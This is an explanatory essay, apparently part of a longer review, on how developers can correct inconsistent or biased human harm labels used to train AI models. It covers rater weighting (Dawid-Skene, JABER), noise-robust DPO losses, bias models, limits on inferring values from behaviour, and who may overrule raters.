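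Fitting weights to old labels can bring back the faults that the developer wanted to remove. SafetyAnalyst fitted its weights to 500 requests already labeled "harmful" or "benign". In the fitted weights, the top three levels of extent counted equally, unlikely effects counted for almost nothing, and defamation outweighed harm to children. These weights sort requests into the two classes very well, but few people would accept them as a view about which harms are worse. To correct inconsistent labels, the developer has to choose the weights on other grounds.

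Side-by-side comparison and unit asking change the question less drastically. Another option is to get raters to judge in the way the training method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) tested this with choices between short drives in a simple game. Showing people the relevant totals or training them in a rule brought their choices close to the intended rule. Rewording the question had weaker effects. In a follow-up experiment, training in one of the rules did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because it tired people out. For harm, the equivalent would be printing the expected harm next to each answer. Raters would probably become more consistent, but they might just be copying the figure.

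### Giving reliable raters more weight

When raters disagree, a developer can give more weight to the ones with better records. The classic method is the Dawid-Skene procedure. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has a fixed chance of making each kind of error, such as writing "mild" when the truth is "severe". It also assumes that, given the true label, raters' errors are independent of each other.

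Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at the start, so the procedure estimates them in turn:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose the procedure estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater says outcome A is worse, and the other two say outcome B is. If both were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

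(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4,

so A has an 80% chance of being the true label even though it lost the vote. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the procedure over majority voting when raters make different kinds of errors.

The procedure fails when raters make the same error. Suppose four of five raters favour named victims and the fifth doesn't. The procedure's first guess at the correct label follows the majority, so those four raters appear highly accurate. If it estimates their accuracy at 95%, their votes alone give odds of about 130,000 to 1 in favour of their label. In a dataset made up entirely of such pairs, the fifth rater would seem to be wrong nearly every time, and the procedure would count that rater's answers as further evidence for the opposite label. But the four votes have a common cause, so together they provide little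 more evidence than one. GLAD, a later version, also estimates how difficult each item is, but this doesn't help because an item on which everyone makes the same mistake appears easy.

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods which assume independent raters can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists. For example, if reviewers independently approve correct labels 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, five approvals multiply the odds that a label is correct by 4.5⁵, or about 1,800. But if a shared bias makes reviewers approve a particular wrong label 90% of the time too, five approvals of that label are no evidence that it is correct.

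Their method allows for two possibilities, that the label is right or that it is wrong but popular. It can then request a fresh label or send the case to an arbitrator instead of requesting another review. In simulations where shared bias made reviews unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by about 5% compared with tracking the two possibilities separately. The method also made no labelling errors in a test on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. However, an arbitrator can look up a fact, while deciding whether a thousand broken legs are worse than a death is itself a moral judgement. The method also requires knowing beforehand how strongly each bias affects reviewers.

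Assuming a single true label causes problems even when raters share no bias. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to DICES-350, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Its output was much further from the real spread of opinion than a simple count of the ratings was. Of these tests of rater weighting, this one comes closest to testing harm labels, but it didn't involve trade-offs between victims.

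Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. This avoids judging raters by whether they agree with the majority, but it can't identify a rater who consistently gives too little weight to the number of people harmed.

### Training losses that allow for wrong labels

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change how a model learns from them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses a known share of labels, ε, regardless of what is in the answers. Standard training minimises a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. They replace it with

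[(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the reversed label] ÷ (1 − 2ε).

Suppose 20% of labels are reversed (ε = 0.2) and the model gives the truly better answer a 73% chance of winning. The standard loss is 0.31 when the label is right and 1.31 when it is reversed, so it averages 0.51. The corrected losses in those two cases are −0.02 and 1.65, which average 0.31, the same as the standard loss with clean labels.

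In an earlier example, randomly reversing a fifth of the labels cut the share favouring answer A from 90% to 74%. Training with the corrected loss brings the model's prediction back to (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or 90%. An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which moves the prediction closer to 50%, to about 64%.

The correction needs more labels as ε rises. Chowdhury and colleagues' upper limit on the model's error is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping that limit the same therefore takes about 2.8 times as many labels when ε is 20% and 25 times as many when it is 40%. In tests on film reviews and on HH-RLHF, their method performed better than standard DPO when some labels were artificially reversed.

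Biases about victims wouldn't reverse labels at random. Suppose 90% of correct labels favour saving the larger of two groups, and 20% of all labels are wrong. The last two rows of the table cover equal numbers of pairs, and every error in them comes from raters who favour a small group because they have read a description of it.

| Pairs | Correct labels for the larger group | Actual labels | After correction with ε = 20% |
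|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors everywhere | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| One-sided errors: nobody described | 90% | 90% | 117% |
| One-sided errors: smaller group described | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The correction has no effect on the pairs that need it. For the pairs that were already right, it sets an impossible target of 117%, so training would keep widening the gap between the two scores. If the bias were stronger and only 40% of the labels in the last row favoured the larger group, the correction would lower that share to 33%, making the error worse.

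Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance that a label is reversed vary from item to item. They estimate this chance from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is and the model's scores. When it exceeds 50%, they train the model as if the label favoured the other answer. A developer could add a feature recording whether only one group of victims is described. But Xu and colleagues assume that outside factors, such as distraction, corrupt a sound judgement, whereas numbing would be part of the judgement itself. The labels also can't show whether a 50% split comes from reversed labels or undecided raters. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns more generally that methods which rely on estimated error rates can be brittle in reward modelling.

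Two newer methods look for individual labels that seem wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the chance that each label is reversed. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, the average estimate was 47% for the reversed labels and 20% for the rest. Given one label of each kind, it would assign the reversed one the higher estimate about 73% of the time. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts only labels that conflict with the model's own ranking of the answers. With 10–30% of labels reversed, a model trained this way won more comparisons than one trained by standard DPO on clean labels.

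These results are impressive against artificial errors, but the same approach could backfire on a shared bias. If most raters ignore the number of victims, the model will learn to ignore it too, and the labels it wrongly "corrects" will include those from the few raters who took the number into account. The second paper also shows that when each comparison has only one label, reversed labels are recoverable only if one answer is clearly better, which is not the case for many trade-offs between victims.

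### Modelling the bias and reversing it

If a developer knows how raters distort their values, it can work backwards from their answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) did this for choices under risk in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. Suppose someone is indifferent between being blind and having an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. The usual calculation makes blindness 0.2 times as bad as death. But according to prospect theory, a psychological model of risky choice, people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. If this person sees full health as a gain and death as a loss, then

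0.8 × (gain from blindness to health) = 2.25 × 0.2 × (loss from blindness to death),

which makes blindness 0.36 times as bad as death.

The full method also corrects for how people misjudge probabilities. In an experiment, it removed the discrepancy between two ways of measuring utility that should have agreed. This is good evidence for the correction, because the method doesn't force the two to match. The experiment didn't involve trade-offs between groups of victims.

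Correcting the square-root rater from earlier sections in the same way is harder than it seems. Suppose this rater gives n deaths a harm score of 4√n and n broken legs a score of √n. One death scores 4, a hundred deaths score 40, and 16 broken legs score the same as one death. The developer suspects numbing and wants the undistorted values, but three explanations fit all the rater's answers equally well.

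| Explanation | Broken legs that equal one death | 100 deaths compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| The severity weights are 4 and 1, and the rater distorts the number of victims | 4 | 100 times as bad |
| The severity weights are 16 and 1, and the rater distorts the total harm | 16 | 100 times as bad |
| The rater distorts nothing and means every answer | 16 | 10 times as bad |

The developer can't tell the first two explanations apart, because 4√n equals √(16n). Under the first, it should square only the part of the score that comes from the number of victims. Under the second, it should square the whole score, and under the third, it should leave the scores unchanged.

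Even a developer who chose correctly would face practical problems. A Bradley-Terry model fits only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. In the earlier example, the square-root rater's fitted scores for saving 100, 400 and 900 people were 0, 1 and 2. Squaring them gives 0, 1 and 4, which makes the second step three times the first, but the real steps are 300 and 500 lives. The developer would have to add 1 to each score before squaring, and would know to do this only if the data included an outcome in which nobody was saved.

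Correcting with the wrong curve can also introduce large errors. If a rater uses a power of 0.5 and the developer assumes 0.32, the figure from the judgements of war deaths, the "corrected" value of 100 lives is about 1,300 times that of one, instead of 100 times.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows how observing people in a range of situations can help infer their preferences from inconsistent choices. The paper's program infers preferences from the routes people walk to restaurants on a small map. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard method infers that this person prefers doughnuts. The program also allows for the possibility that people may give in to temptation when they pass close to a shop, and it estimates a 59% chance that the person prefers the café. When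 the researchers asked 120 people to explain similar routes, the participants also favoured explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

This works because a tempted person and a doughnut lover would take different routes on some maps. A developer could look for a similar contrast in judgments about victims, such as whether a rater values rescuing a hundred lost hikers one at a time more than rescuing a hundred ferry passengers at once. But Evans and colleagues told the program which biases were possible, and they tested it on restaurant choices, where most people agree about what temptation looks like, not on harms.

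### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the table's problem is general. They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden parts, the person's values and a "planner" that contains all the person's biases and turns those values into actions. For any behaviour and any set of values, some planner would produce that behaviour from those values.

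Suppose a rater always saves the larger group. The rater may value lives and choose well, may want people to die but always choose the option that serves this aim worst, or may value nothing and act from habit. More observations can't show which is true, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the rater would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanation with reversed values is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Explanations in which the person has no biases, or no values at all, are among the shortest possible. The sensible explanation has to describe each bias in detail, so it is probably longer, though the argument for this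 last step is informal.

Correction may still be possible despite this result, but a developer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people value or what counts as a mistake that don't come from observing them. People must already share many of these, because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. One modest assumption is that restating the same death toll shouldn't change how bad it is. If so, the near-linear judgements of deaths per day or the flat judgements of deaths per war must be distorted, or both, but the assumption doesn't determine which.

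*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing all the facts. For example, a dispatcher who sends an ambulance whenever the chance of a heart attack exceeds 10% treats a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a wasted trip. The paper proves that an observer can learn such a trade-off exactly, even from someone who decides imperfectly, and that uncertain cases make it easier. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method assumes that the person is trading off those two mistakes. The result is theoretical, but it suggests asking raters at what risk to a large group they would stop helping a smaller one.

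Developers could also ask raters which of their answers they stand by. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of this because the order of questions can change people's views of their own values, and hearing an argument can change their views of what is rational. A rater's endorsement is therefore further evidence about their values, but it doesn't settle what those values are.

### Who may overrule a label

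*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, which differ in when the developer may overrule them. If raters extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider, the developer can change any label it disagrees with. If they provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, the developer needs better evidence to set their labels aside. If they have authority to decide how the system behaves, the developer has a reason to comply even when it thinks they are wrong.

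Coyne recommends splitting a labelling task into parts and choosing a role for each. In the pool example, the number of swimmers and the chance of injury are matters of evidence, so an expert on chlorine should be able to overrule a rater. How bad a week of sore lungs is compared with a death, and whether enough sore lungs can ever outweigh a death, are questions of value. These could be decided by the rater after reflection, by a panel or by the developer.

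**The rater on reflection.** Baron tested a light form of reflection with 58 people who compared health conditions such as partial and complete deafness. They later saw their answers again in linked groups of three and could change them. For some groups, the screen also showed a consistent set of numbers, which they could ignore. For direct judgements, the typical gap between the stated and implied answers fell from a factor of about 2.2 to 1.6 without the suggested numbers and 1.4 with them, so most of the improvement came from answering again with the related questions in view. Like the consistency training described earlier, this study concerned the severity of conditions, not the number of victims. Reflection also can't help with a rater who has thought about numbers and still cares little about them.

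**A panel.** Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority over a developer, but a random or representative group could have some if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Paid contractors chosen for their labelling skill are not such a group. A panel would do better to vote on general rules and severity weights than on pairs of outcomes, because majority votes on pairs can form a cycle even when no member's views do. High agreement among members wouldn't show that the panel was working well, since its purpose is to represent people who disagree.

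A developer could write down a principle, such as that every death counts equally, and change any label that conflicts with it. The labels would then be consistent, and outsiders could criticise the principle directly. But the changed labels would no longer be independent evidence of what people think. This hardly matters for answers that are mistakes on nearly every moral view, such as different answers to two wordings of the same question. But if the developer also rewrites the labels of raters who won't let headaches outweigh a death, it is taking a side in an unresolved dispute. It should at least keep the original labels, so that others can see which judgements came from raters and train a model on them instead.
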